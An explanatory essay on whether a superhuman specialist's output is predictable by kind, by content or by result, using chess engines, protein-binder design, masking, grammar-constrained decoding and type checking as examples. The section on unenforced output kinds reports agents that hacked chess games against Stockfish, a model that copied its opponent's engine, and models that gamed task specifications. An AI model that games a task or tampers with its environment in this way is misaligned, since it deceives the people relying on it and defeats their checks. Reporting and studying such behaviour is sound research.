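# Knowing what kind of output a superhuman specialist will produce versus knowing which output

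## Three things one can predict about an answer

A superhuman specialist is a computer system that outperforms the best human experts at one bounded task and is built or used only for that task. Chess engines are a familiar example. A user enters a position, the engine returns a move, and no grandmaster expects to win a match against it. Programs that predict the shapes of proteins, design new molecules or lay out circuits can be superhuman specialists too. Their users know what form the answer will take before they know the answer. Whether that makes such a system safe depends on exactly what they know in advance, because "predictable" can mean several things.

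The definition of a superhuman specialist combines breadth and strength. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, call a system narrow if it handles a "clearly scoped task or set of tasks" and superhuman if it outperforms every human at that work. They class the chess engine Stockfish and AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins, as both. They place Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, one level lower. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, reserve the word "superintelligence" for systems with superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks, and they explicitly exclude AlphaFold.

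Stockfish is a free, open-source chess engine. According to the Stockfish team's notes for version 18, it is stronger than any human even on old or low-end hardware, and on the best hardware it can search more than 500 million positions a second. Version 19 gained up to 44 more points on the Elo scale, which rates chess players.

BindCraft, the subject of *One shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft* (2025), designs binders, which are proteins that attach to a chosen target protein. According to a review, *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures*, the user picks a target and a range of lengths for the binder, and can also mark the region to bind. The program starts from a random string of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. AlphaFold2 predicts how that string and the target would fit together and gives the prediction a confidence score. BindCraft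 then works backwards from the score to find changes to the string that would raise it. Other programs help to refine the sequence and check the structure. The output is a string of letters that a laboratory can order as a gene and test.

"Superhuman" fits less exactly here than in chess because no rating list ranks binder designers. The case for the label rests partly on AlphaFold, the model at BindCraft's core. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) counts AlphaFold as superhuman because it predicts structures more accurately than the most capable scientists. The case also rests on the experience of one of BindCraft's developers, who, according to *Behind the Paper*, had tried for years to design binders against the gene-editing protein Cas9, and every method had failed.

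### Kind, content and result

Suppose a spectator is about to use Stockfish to choose White's move in a chess position. The spectator can predict the kind of output, which is a legal move. They can also make a riskier prediction about its content, such as that the move will be knight to f5. Finally, they can predict the result, which is that White will beat the amateur playing Black if Stockfish keeps choosing White's moves.

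Y stands for the kind of output, the set of everything the system can emit, and y stands for the content, the one member of Y that it emits on a given occasion. At the start of a chess game, Y has twenty members, sixteen pawn moves and four knight moves. For a protein design tool told to return between 50 and 120 amino acids, Y is the set of all strings of those lengths. With twenty amino acids possible at each position, the number of such strings has 157 digits.

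Kind-level predictability means knowing in advance what kind of output the specialist will produce. Content-level predictability means knowing which output of that kind it will produce. Result-level predictability means knowing that the output will succeed at its task, without knowing what the output is.

In *Cognitive uncontainability*, the AI-risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) imagines a novice playing against one of the strongest chess programs. The novice cannot foresee everything the program might do on the chessboard, but does know that it "won't suddenly reach out and upset the board". The novice knows this from the equipment rather than from skill at chess, because the program emits moves and a person or software carries them out. An output's consumer is whatever takes the output and acts on it, which may be a game board, a laboratory, a factory, a computer or a person.

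Yudkowsky also warns that every game and every computer is part of the real world, which is vastly more complicated than the game. Even the prediction that a chess engine will make a legal move can fail. Stockfish 19, for example, prints an error message and shuts down if someone enters an invalid position.

### Each prediction without the others

A program that picks legal chess moves at random produces the same kind of output as Stockfish, a legal move. Nobody can predict which move it will play next, and it will lose to any competent opponent. Being able to predict the kind of output a system will produce is therefore no evidence that the system is skilled.

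Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article from an online reference work on AI alignment, uses a random chess player to distinguish predicting an answer's content from predicting its result. When Deep Blue has twenty legal moves, a spectator who knows only the rules can give each one 5% and be well calibrated, meaning that moves rated at 5% are played 5% of the time. RandomBlue is a player that draws its moves at random from the spectator's probabilities. The spectator has the same forecast of the next move for both players but expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. A surprising move pushes these expectations further apart, because Deep Blue's move is likely to be better than the spectator had realised, while RandomBlue's is probably just bad.

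So the forecast of victory can't rest on a forecast of moves. In an earlier essay, *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky asks what it means to believe that Kasparov is better than some lesser grandmaster if one's guesses about their next moves would be identical. He answers that it means expecting the game to end in a win for Kasparov, so a draw or a loss would count against the belief. Holding it requires knowing what Kasparov is trying to achieve and being confident that he is good enough to achieve it. An online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the heading *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, makes the same point about Stockfish 17, whose victory over a weaker player is easy to predict even though that player would find its moves hard to predict.

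One can predict the result of an answer without even knowing what kind of answer it will be. In the same 2008 essay, a local friend drives Yudkowsky to the airport through an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky can't predict any of the turns, but he confidently predicts that they will arrive. If the friend had promised only to get him there, without saying whether by car or by train, he could still have counted on making his flight.

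It is also common to know the content without the result. Some players open every game with the king's pawn, and anyone can predict that move with no idea who will win. (Whoever knows the content knows the kind as well, since y is a member of Y.)

In noughts and crosses, one can make all three predictions correctly. If the opponent opens in a corner, a perfect player takes the centre, because every other reply loses to correct play. The game then ends in a draw if the opponent knows the basic strategy, and a draw is the best result available. People can also play this game perfectly, so no program can be superhuman at it. Where several moves are equally good, predicting the move also requires knowing how the program chooses among them.

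Even when the set Y of possible outputs is small, an observer may be unable to rule any of them out. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) describe a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Observers have full data on what each treatment does, and they assume that the AI has learned those effects correctly and picks the treatment with the higher expected benefit. A clinic then extends the system to patients taking a second drug that holds their blood pressure fixed. Two models of the disease fit all the earlier data equally well but predict that opposite treatments are better for the new patients. The observers cannot tell which model underlies the AI's choices, so they cannot rule out either treatment.

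Bellot and colleagues call predictability weak when observers can rule out at least one decision, and strong when they can rule out all but one. Strong predictability is close to knowing the content. Weak predictability differs from knowing the kind, though the two look similar, because it depends on an assumption about competence. Observers rule out a decision by proving that a competent system would find it inferior, so the proof fails if the system is less competent than they assumed. Knowing the kind requires no such assumption, since upsetting the board lies outside a chess program's Y however well or badly the program plays.

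In protein design, results can be predicted to a degree. In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, Shanehsazzadeh (2026) had Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude run specialist design programs, including a build of BindCraft, with instructions to deliver small proteins of 50 to 120 amino acids. The kind of output was known in advance. Outside laboratories made and tested 1,320 designs against 15 targets, and 354 of them (27%) bound, though none of the designs for one target did. BindCraft's developers report success rates from 10% to 100%, depending on the target.

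*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines unpredictability as the lowest expected error that any forecaster can reach with a fixed amount of data and computing power. A common measure of error is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. If a fraction p of attempts succeed and the forecaster always says p, the expected error is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). For a forecaster who knows only the overall rate of 27%, the expected error is about 0.20, not far below the 0.25 for a fair coin. For Stockfish against an amateur, it is close to zero. It is also zero for a system that always fails, so result-level predictability has to mean foreseeing success, not just foreseeing the outcome.

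The definition also makes predictability depend on who is forecasting. A second copy of Stockfish with the same settings may well predict the first copy's move, but a person who consults the second copy has only run the engine and hasn't predicted the move themselves. Ordinary usage blurs this distinction. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) reports that one of 20 crowdworkers, when asked what it means to feel that one can predict an AI system, answered that a given input should always produce the same output. An engine can meet that standard and still surprise everyone with its move the first time it analyzes a position.

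### Before and after the answer appears

Everything so far concerns prediction, which happens before the system runs. Once the system has produced y, the task is to evaluate whether that particular answer is good and whether it is harmless. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* makes the same distinction. An anticipative predictor estimates the quality of the outcome from the task, the system and the user. A reactive predictor, such as a content filter, also uses the output. The paper argues that judging is easier with the output available, especially for safety, but this requires running the system first.

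Checking an answer can be much easier than predicting it. Few people can say in advance what 48,271 times 90,356 is, but anyone with a pencil can check a calculator's answer. In other cases, seeing the answer helps less. For example, human professionals thought the Go program AlphaGo was making mistakes, as Yudkowsky recounts in a text on the Future of Life Institute's website.

Protein design falls in between. In Shanehsazzadeh's experiment, software scored the candidate strings before any laboratory made them. Of the designs that Claude ranked first for their target, 49% bound, compared with 27% of all designs. Knowing the string improved the forecast considerably, but about half of the top-ranked designs still failed. Such software can serve as a checker, a procedure that accepts or rejects an individual output before anyone uses it.

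These checks tested for binding, but an output can succeed at its task and still do harm. The safe set, S, contains the outputs whose harm stays below a stated limit in a stated context of use. In a friendly game, every legal move belongs to S, including blunders. The precursor of insulin and several of the toxins in cobra venom are all strings of between 50 and 120 amino acids, and all belong to the protein tool's Y. Whether a given string belongs to S depends on who makes it and what they do with it.

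People already hope that keeping AI narrow will keep it safe. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which counts chess programs and AlphaFold as narrow AI, argues for building tools instead of general intelligence. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests training a narrow AI in a carefully chosen domain, so that it has no expert knowledge of persuasion or hacking. The paper argues that even if this AI were superhuman in its domain, there would be strong assurances that it "cannot by itself escape human control". It allows for exceptions, such as collusion between narrow systems with complementary skills.

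That argument rests on what information the system lacks, and it concerns escape. A protein tool that never escapes can still output the sequence of a toxin. A simpler and more common reassurance is that we know what kind of output the system produces. What can we conclude about safety from that?

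## How the kind of output is fixed, and how firmly

How sure we can be of the kind of output depends partly on how we know it. A chess program may be unable to output anything except a legal move because of how it works. But if people expect legal moves only because they have never seen it output anything else, they are generalising from experience and could be wrong about the next game.

### Slots and masks

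AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, has its kind of output built in. DeepMind trained a separate neural network for each game, which takes in a position and returns a list of probabilities, one for each move it might play. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the list for chess, which has 4,672 slots, 73 for each of the 64 squares a piece might start from. Of each square's 73 slots, 56 cover moves in a straight line, up to seven squares in any of eight directions. Eight cover the knight's jumps, and nine cover pawns that reach the far side of the board and become a knight, bishop or rook instead of a queen.

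The network has no slot for moving twice in a row or for doing anything outside chess, but many of its slots stand for moves that are illegal in a given position. A knight in the corner has eight slots, and six of them point off the board. So the program applies a mask. It works out the legal moves from the rules of chess, which Silver and colleagues supplied, sets the probability of every other slot to zero, and scales up the rest to add up to one. Suppose there were only four slots, with probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, and the first was illegal. After masking, the other three would have 60%, 30% and 10%. AlphaZero then searches through the positions that legal moves lead to and plays the move its search visited most often.

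None of this requires the network to understand the rules or to play well. The guarantee rests on the code that lists the legal moves. If a bug in that code let the king castle out of check, AlphaZero would castle out of check whenever it looked strong. (Strictly, its Y in matches was slightly larger than the set of legal moves, because a separate rule let it resign when its chances looked poor.)

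The layout of the slots matters much less than the mask. Lc0 is an open-source engine that largely follows AlphaZero's design, and its *Alphazero Primer* describes a list of just 1,862 moves, with illegal ones masked in the same way. For Go, Silver and colleagues used 362 slots, one for each of the 361 points on the board and one for passing.

A program that writes protein sequences doesn't need a mask, because any string of its 20 amino-acid letters is a sequence. The kind of output is very firmly fixed, but it includes strings that would never fold into a working protein.

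The consumer of the output can also enforce the rules. PettingZoo, a library of games for training AI players, gives each player a mask of legal moves, but the player can ignore it. An illegal move ends the game, and the player who made it scores −1. The rules still hold, but the player's Y includes illegal moves.

### A grammar for a language model

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, writes in tokens, short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. At each step it gives a probability to every token in a vocabulary of tens of thousands, picks one and repeats. Without constraints, it can write anything. Grammar-constrained decoding applies AlphaZero's method to these choices. The user supplies a grammar, a set of rules for what counts as a valid string, and a program masks every token that would make it impossible to complete a valid string.

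*Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Bhat, Dandu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in JSON, a format programs use to exchange data. Someone asks a model for a city, a number of days and a temperature unit. Without a mask, the model supplies all three but leaves out some quotation marks and adds a stray comma, so the receiving program rejects the answer. With the mask, the model gives the same information in valid JSON.

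In chess, the mask depends only on the current position, whereas a grammar mask also depends on how the text could continue. In a grammar for sums with brackets, for example, the model may write a plus sign after "1", because "1+2" is a valid sum, but it may not write a closing bracket, because no bracket is open. After "(1", it may write a closing bracket. If w is the text so far and v is a candidate token, the mask should allow v exactly when some further text u would make wvu valid. Computer scientists call a mask sound if every token it allows leaves a valid ending possible, and complete if it never blocks a token that could lead to one.

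Achieving both is difficult because tokens don't match the units of the grammar. A single token might contain the word "true", only "tru", or two closing brackets. Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, found that existing tools blocked tokens they should have allowed, or never finished processing some simple grammars. They built a cleaner tool, GreatGramma. While trying to prove GreatGramma correct in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, Bhat and colleagues found a bug in the published design. It could let the model stop after "ab" when the only valid strings were "a", "aba", "ababa" and so on. They fixed the bug and proved the corrected version sound and complete.

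One condition of the proof is that the grammar has a whitespace character that always separates its units and never changes the meaning. The proof's JSON example meets this condition, but Python, where indentation carries meaning, may not. The mask also can't ensure that the model reaches an ending. If the model keeps opening brackets, its output is valid at every step, since the brackets could always be closed later, but it may hit its length limit first. *Stay Within Your Bounds* (Collura, Tit and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by estimating how far each partial answer is from a valid ending and steering the model towards one in time.

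Even when all this works, it guarantees only the form of the answer. A model asked about Rome can still return valid JSON about Paris.

### What a type checker promises

Programmers have long relied on a similar guarantee. A type is a kind of value, such as whole numbers, lists, or the truth values true and false. A type checker reads a program before it runs and rejects it if the types don't fit together, for example if the program would add a number to a truth value. Milner (1978), in *A Theory of Type Polymorphism in Programming*, proved the result that programmers now quote as "well-typed programs cannot go wrong".

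In Milner's proof, "wrong" is a special value that stands for a failure while the program is running. His small language has only two such failures. One is a condition that is neither true nor false, as in "if 7, then stop". The other is using a non-function as a function, such as applying the number 3 to the number 5. Milner showed that every well-typed expression evaluates to a value of its own type. Since "wrong" has no type, no well-typed expression can evaluate to it.

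That still allows many mistakes. A function that should double a number but squares it still takes a whole number and returns a whole number, so it passes. A program that runs forever can pass too, because Milner includes in every type an undefined value that stands for a computation that never returns. The blog post *Ill-phrased slogans don't go right* (2012) criticizes the slogan as true only under "an extraordinarily narrow definition" of going wrong, which an innocent listener would almost never guess.

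The complaint about the slogan is fair, but type checking is more useful than the complaint suggests. By 1978, programmers had been using a checker of this sort for nearly two years, and Milner reports that it caught a significant proportion of their errors. Type rules can also reduce errors in code written by language models. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) uses them to block tokens that would break the rules as the model writes. This cut compilation errors by 75% and 52% on two sets of programming problems. More of the programs also worked correctly, since a program has to compile before it can run, but a program that compiles may still do the wrong thing.

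Narrowing the kind of output can exclude good outputs along with bad ones. Milner gives the example of a function that applies another function to both halves of a pair. A programmer might want to use it to reverse both a list of numbers and a list of words. The program would work, but Milner's checker rejects it because the two lists have different types.

### When nobody enforces the kind

Language models can also play chess without a mask, by writing their moves as text. *ChessArena* (2025) had many of them play and recorded how often they gave a legal move, an illegal move or something the software couldn't read as a move. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro often failed to give their answer in the required format, even though they ranked second and fourth.

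Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, found a more striking failure in early 2025. It told language-model agents, which can operate a computer as well as write text, to beat Stockfish. The agents were far too weak to win by playing chess, and some tampered with the game instead. According to TIME, Palisade ran hundreds of trials with each of seven models. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of its trials and succeeded in 6%. DeepSeek R1 tried in 11% and never succeeded. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried only after the researchers gave them hints, while o1 and o3-mini didn't try at all.

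Those figures were approximate. Developers can change a model without telling anyone, and Palisade left out preliminary tests in which o1-preview had cheated more often, because the rate later fell. Heavy demand for R1 had also limited its thinking time, so the study probably underestimated how often R1 could succeed. Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, points to a revised version of the study from August 2025, whose figures replace the ones in the press. In that version, o1-preview tried to cheat in 36% of 123 runs, while o3 hacked the game in 88% of its runs and never won fairly.

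This doesn't show that a chess engine might break out of its game, because the agents were general-purpose models. Stockfish, their opponent, could emit only moves, while the agents could emit commands to a computer, including commands that made moves. Anyone who expected only chess moves from the agents had confused their task with their Y. If the same models were connected only to the board, and their text were masked so that they could write only legal moves, they would be as confined as AlphaZero. The kind of output therefore depends on the whole system, including the mask and the connections, and the same model can have a different Y in each system.

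Masking illegal moves would not be enough if the other connections were left open. In echohive's *Astra Chess Reward Hacking*, a small pilot from September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used its opponent's chess engine to choose its own moves in three of ten games. A legality check would not have caught this, because a chess engine suggests legal moves. When the prompt appealed to honesty and integrity, the model did this in none of ten games, but twenty games are too few to show that the prompt made the difference.

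In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) call Palisade's chess test a single toy setting. They built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its users didn't want, such as recording an invalid sale to meet a quota. Every leading model they tested did so at least some of the time in most of the settings. Telling the models not to exploit particular features of a task substantially reduced this behavior but didn't eliminate it.

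Newer models vary widely in how often they cheat. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports tests by the AI safety firm Gray Swan in which GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. These rates measure what each model tends to do, whereas a mask, if its code is correct, gives a rate of zero for the outputs it blocks, whatever the model's tendencies.

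### How much each kind leaves open

Even when the kind of output is perfectly enforced, the specific output can remain almost entirely undecided. A set of N possible outputs leaves log₂ N bits open, roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify one output if each question halves the options. A chess position has about 35 legal moves on average, so knowing only that a move will be legal leaves about 5.1 bits open.

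| Output | Possible outputs | Bits left open |
|---|---|---|
| One chess move | about 35 | 5.1 |
| One stone in Go, on an empty board | 361 | 8.5 |
| A protein of 100 amino acids | 20¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁰ | 432 |
| A chatbot's reply of 100 tokens, from a vocabulary of 50,000 | about 10⁴⁷⁰ | 1,561 |

These figures apply to someone who knows only the kind of output. A chess player can dismiss many of the 35 moves as blunders, and most strings of 100 tokens are gibberish. The figures also depend on what counts as one output. A sequence of 40 chess moves leaves about 205 bits of uncertainty, less than half as much as one protein.

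A format can be much less strict than it looks. In the JSON example, the temperature unit must be "C" or "F", which leaves one bit open. If the number of days had to be between one and seven and the city had to come from a list of 1,000, the whole answer would leave about 14 bits open. But the grammar that Bhat and colleagues use allows any text as the city name, so a model could write a letter or a computer virus there and the output would still be valid JSON.

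### The triviality objection

We also know that a chatbot will produce text. This is as firmly fixed as AlphaZero's kind of output, because a language model can only output tokens. But knowing this doesn't make a chatbot safe, since scam emails and recipes for poison are text too. Likewise, knowing that every digital system outputs strings of zeros and ones doesn't make a computer safe.

I think this objection succeeds against anyone whose only reassurance is "we know what kind of output it produces". Every system produces some kind of output, so knowing the kind can't by itself separate safe systems from dangerous ones. The claim is reassuring only if the kind has few enough members for people to examine them all, or if every member is harmless, meaning that every member of Y is also in the safe set S.

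Having few possible outputs helps only if someone examines them. A controller that can only open a dam's floodgates or keep them shut has two possible outputs, and one of them could drown people downstream. Having many possible outputs isn't necessarily dangerous either. A program that picks one of 20 colours for each of 100 bathroom tiles has as many possible outputs as one that designs proteins of 100 amino acids, but a bad choice of tiles would only look ugly.

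The objection also shows that we can make the kind of output as easy to know as we like by choosing a broad enough description. We could describe the same answer from a language model as a string of bits, as text, as a JSON object, as a city with a number of days and a temperature unit, or as "Paris, three days, Celsius". Each description fits fewer possible answers than the one before, and the last gives the content itself. In Palisade's tests, a prediction that o3 would produce text would have been right in every run, while a prediction that it would produce only chess moves would have been wrong in 88% of them.

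Defining Y as everything a system *can* emit removes much of this freedom. When Stockfish chooses a move, its Y is the set of legal moves in that position, even though it prints the move as text. A chatbot's Y is every string its tokens can spell, up to its maximum length. Unhelpful answers remain in Y until something prevents them, even though the chatbot's developer may prefer to describe the kind as "helpful answers".

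*GrammarRL* (2026) notes that masking works for any constraint that lets a program determine, from the text so far, which tokens may come next. The rules of chess and the grammar of JSON meet this condition. Researchers are extending the method from the syntax of code to its meaning, as in *ChopChop* (2025), and a developer can even require every answer to come with a proof that a computer can check. A mask for harmless text would be much harder to build, because harm often depends on who reads the text and what they do next. A harmful text can also begin innocently. "Mix the two liquids in a glass bowl" could be the start of a recipe for salad dressing or for poison, so a mask that blocks only tokens with no harmless continuation would have to let it through.

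## Why experts cannot say which answer will come

A strong chess player can often narrow an engine's next move to a few candidates. If the engine's queen is under attack, for example, only two or three replies may be worth considering. But no grandmaster can predict a superhuman engine's moves throughout a whole game, and arguably nobody ever could without a machine's help.

### From fiction to chess

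The argument began as a problem for writers. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction author, wanted to write about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell sent a rejection that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can easily tell readers that a character is a genius, but showing what the genius does is harder because the author has to think of it first.

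Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* argues that if you knew exactly where Deep Blue would move in any position, you could play at least as well by making those moves yourself. Its programmers couldn't play that well, so they gave up the ability to predict its exact moves when they made it better than themselves. The principle applies only to predictions made "without machine aid" in games too complicated for perfect play.

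The words "in any position" matter because someone can memorise all of Deep Blue's moves in one game and still play chess badly. To play well by predicting its moves, they would have to know what it would do in positions it has never faced.

If you can predict every move a chess program makes, you must play at least as well as it does, but failing to predict its moves doesn't mean you play worse. RandomBlue, which draws its moves at random from a spectator's own forecast of Deep Blue's moves, is as hard for that spectator to predict as Deep Blue is, yet it loses. In protein design, many different strings of amino acids may bind the same target, so two equally good designers could easily choose different ones. BindCraft also starts from a random string, so even its developers can't say what the final string will be.

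### Same forecast, different winner

A spectator can have the same forecast of the next move for Deep Blue and RandomBlue, yet expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. A very small game shows how this is possible.

Suppose the game comes down to a choice between moves A and B, one of which wins and the other loses. The rules determine which one wins, but the spectator can't work it out and, from experience, gives A a 90% chance. The engine can work it out and will play the winning move, so the spectator must also give A a 90% chance of being the engine's move. The random player uses the spectator's percentages, so it also plays A 90% of the time.

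The engine is certain to win. The random player wins only if it draws the right move, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. If the game had ten such choices and a single mistake lost it, the engine would still be certain to win, but the random player's chances would fall to about 14%.

Now suppose the spectator sees move B. If the engine played it, B must be the winning move, because the engine would not have played it otherwise. If the random player played it, the chance that B wins is still 10%.

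The forecast of the move leaves out the connection between choosing a move and the move being good. For any player,

P(win) = Σ P(m) × P(m wins | the player chose m),

where the sum runs over the possible moves m. The spectator's P(m) is the same for both players. But a random draw carries no information about which move wins, so for the random player the last factor is simply the spectator's original estimate for that move. For the engine, it is 1.

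A spectator with unlimited time to calculate would know which move wins and give it a probability of 100%. The random player would then always play that move and be as good as the engine. So the difference between the two players comes entirely from what the spectator hasn't worked out.

Some readers of Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* thought there was nothing special about knowing where something will end up without knowing how it will get there. One pointed out that a pinball's path is very hard to calculate, but the ball always ends up in the hole at the bottom. Another replied that you can work out from the odds of each bounce that the ball will reach the bottom, but knowing the odds of each of Kasparov's moves isn't enough to tell you that he will win unless you also know that he is trying to.

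A commenter on the same essay suggested a better comparison, a thermostat. If you set one to 20°C, you can predict the room's temperature months ahead, but not when the heating will come on. Like a chess engine, the thermostat acts to bring about a particular result, but the two are hard to predict for different reasons. You can't predict the heating because you can't predict the weather. If you knew the outdoor temperature minute by minute, you could say exactly when the heating would switch on. A chess player can see the whole board and still not know what the engine will do, because predicting its move would take a calculation too long for a person to carry out.

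### Testing a proof

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turns Vinge's argument into a short proof by contradiction. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence. Then that person can make the same decisions, which makes them as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions. Yampolskiy adds that narrow systems are already unpredictable in this way. The developers of Deep Blue and AlphaZero didn't know which move their program would make on each turn, only that it would try to win.

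The proof is about whether people can "precisely and consistently predict" such a system, but they can predict many of its outputs without meeting that standard. When there is only one legal way out of check, anyone who knows the rules can name the next move. Suppose a grandmaster could name 95% of an engine's moves. If the errors were independent, the chance of predicting all 40 moves in a game would be 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. A player who copied these predictions would depart from the engine's choice about twice a game, and one bad departure can lose the game. Someone can therefore predict an engine's moves very accurately and still be a much weaker player.

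The proof doesn't rule out good probability estimates, and Yampolskiy grants that people can still do better than chance. A grandmaster might give one move a 60% chance of being played, another 30%, and the rest 10% in total. If that forecast is calibrated, it is much more informative than a beginner's 5% for each of 20 moves.

Running a second copy of the program also gets around the limit, but then a machine makes the prediction. A reader of Arbital's article asked whether a person could instead do all of Deep Blue's calculations on paper. In principle a person could, but at one position a minute, without breaks, it would take about 950 years to work through the 500 million positions that Stockfish can search in a second. The reader's point was that people could then be called as competent as the machine, only slower. If so, the proof fails, because a slow person with enough paper could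 make all the same decisions. The proof works if being smart includes being able to answer before the game is over, which is what matters to anyone who wants a prediction.

Nor does the proof apply to noughts and crosses, where no program can be superhuman.

Yampolskiy also appeals to Rice's theorem, a result in theoretical computer science that no single procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour, such as producing a particular output. But we usually want to know about one particular program. A chess engine with a time limit always stops, so we can find its move by running it. We can also establish that AlphaZero's next move will be legal without running it, by checking that its code masks out illegal moves. In work that Yampolskiy himself cites, Israeli and Goldenfeld studied cellular automata, grids of cells that change step by step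 according to simple rules. They found that some automata offer no shortcut for predicting every cell but become predictable when described more coarsely.

His conclusion that unpredictability "will forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility" is much stronger than his proof supports. It would follow only if we had to know which output was coming to know that it was harmless. Nobody can predict Stockfish's moves in a friendly game, but none of the moves it could make would hurt anyone.

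Arbital draws a more careful conclusion about one agent designing another. The designer has to approve the new agent without knowing exactly what it will do, so it must rely on statements that cover all the agent's possible actions. For example, the designer of a chess-playing agent can't know that it will play knight to f5, but can know that whatever move it plays will be legal and, with enough evidence of its skill, that its moves, whatever they are, will probably win.

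### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) provides some of the best evidence on how many moves an expert can predict in practice, although its main purpose was to find out whether people could learn new ideas from AlphaZero. Four top grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first looked for the best move in chess puzzles on their own. They then studied AlphaZero's moves, and finally tried new puzzles built on the same ideas.

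Each grandmaster saw between 36 and 48 puzzles over the three phases. If each phase had the same number of puzzles, the percentages correspond to 12 per phase for three of the players and 16 for the fourth.

| Grandmaster | Matched AlphaZero before study | Matched AlphaZero on new puzzles after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
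| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

The four, who are among the best chess players in the world, matched AlphaZero's choices on 13 of 52 puzzles in total before studying its moves. After studying them, they matched it on 24, still fewer than half.

These samples are tiny. The fourth grandmaster improved by a single puzzle, and someone who solves three puzzles out of 12 could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 5% to 57%. The study also had no control group of players who took both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's moves in between, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from studying AlphaZero and how much from practice, or from the second set happening to be easier. Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary and describe the result as a proof of concept.

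The low scores at the start should be interpreted even more cautiously, because the researchers chose puzzles that people would find unfamiliar. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), explains how they chose them. AlphaZero's network turns each position into a long list of numbers. The researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines its search had rated as worse. They looked for patterns in the numbers that were consistently stronger along the preferred line, and treated each pattern as a concept that AlphaZero might be using.

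The researchers then filtered the concepts for teachability and novelty. They tested whether a concept was teachable by showing examples to another AI system and checking whether it got better at similar positions. To count as novel, a concept had to contain information that was present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones. The puzzles came from positions that illustrated the remaining concepts.

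In one example, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack the black king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to c1 to regroup on the other side of the board. This relieves the pressure on the black king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

The starting score of 25% reflects how well grandmasters predict AlphaZero's moves where its ideas differ most from theirs. They would surely match many more of its moves in an ordinary game, which includes plenty of obvious recaptures and forced replies.

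In the puzzles, the grandmasters looked for the best move, which is slightly different from predicting what AlphaZero would play. For someone who knows nothing about an opponent's style, the two tasks are the same. Yudkowsky's guess at Kasparov's next move, for example, is the best move Yudkowsky can find. A grandmaster who has studied AlphaZero might predict more accurately by considering how AlphaZero plays, even when they would have chosen a different move themselves.

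### Move 37

The most famous unexpected move by a machine came in March 2016, when AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, played a five-game Go match against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game surprised both Lee and the commentators, and Schut and colleagues use it as their main example of machine knowledge that people lacked.

AlphaGo put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. About 325 points on the board were still empty, so someone who knew nothing about Go and picked one at random would have had about a 1 in 325 chance of naming the right one. If AlphaGo's estimate was accurate, that is about 30 times the chance that an experienced player would have chosen it, so experience, which usually improves a forecast a great deal, made this one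 worse.

That figure came from AlphaGo's model of human play, not from asking professionals to predict AlphaGo's next move. People also remember move 37 because it was so unusual, so it is a poor guide to how surprising an engine's moves are on average.

### Learning the engine's moves

Go players have since had years to study with engines, and they now play more like them. The same paper on social learning describes research that replayed human games from the past 300 years with an engine similar to AlphaGo Zero, a successor of AlphaGo that learned without human games. The engine chose the same move as the human player increasingly often over time, and the agreement rose steeply from 2017, when such an engine became available to the public. *AI-powered mechanisms as judges* notes that top chess players, too, now arguably play more like engines than they used to.

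Even a high rate of agreement would be hard to interpret. Professionals and engines both make the forced replies and the obvious captures, so an average over all moves overstates how well professionals predict engines when the choice is difficult. The increase in agreement may also not all come from copying engines, because two good players will agree more often if both find good moves.

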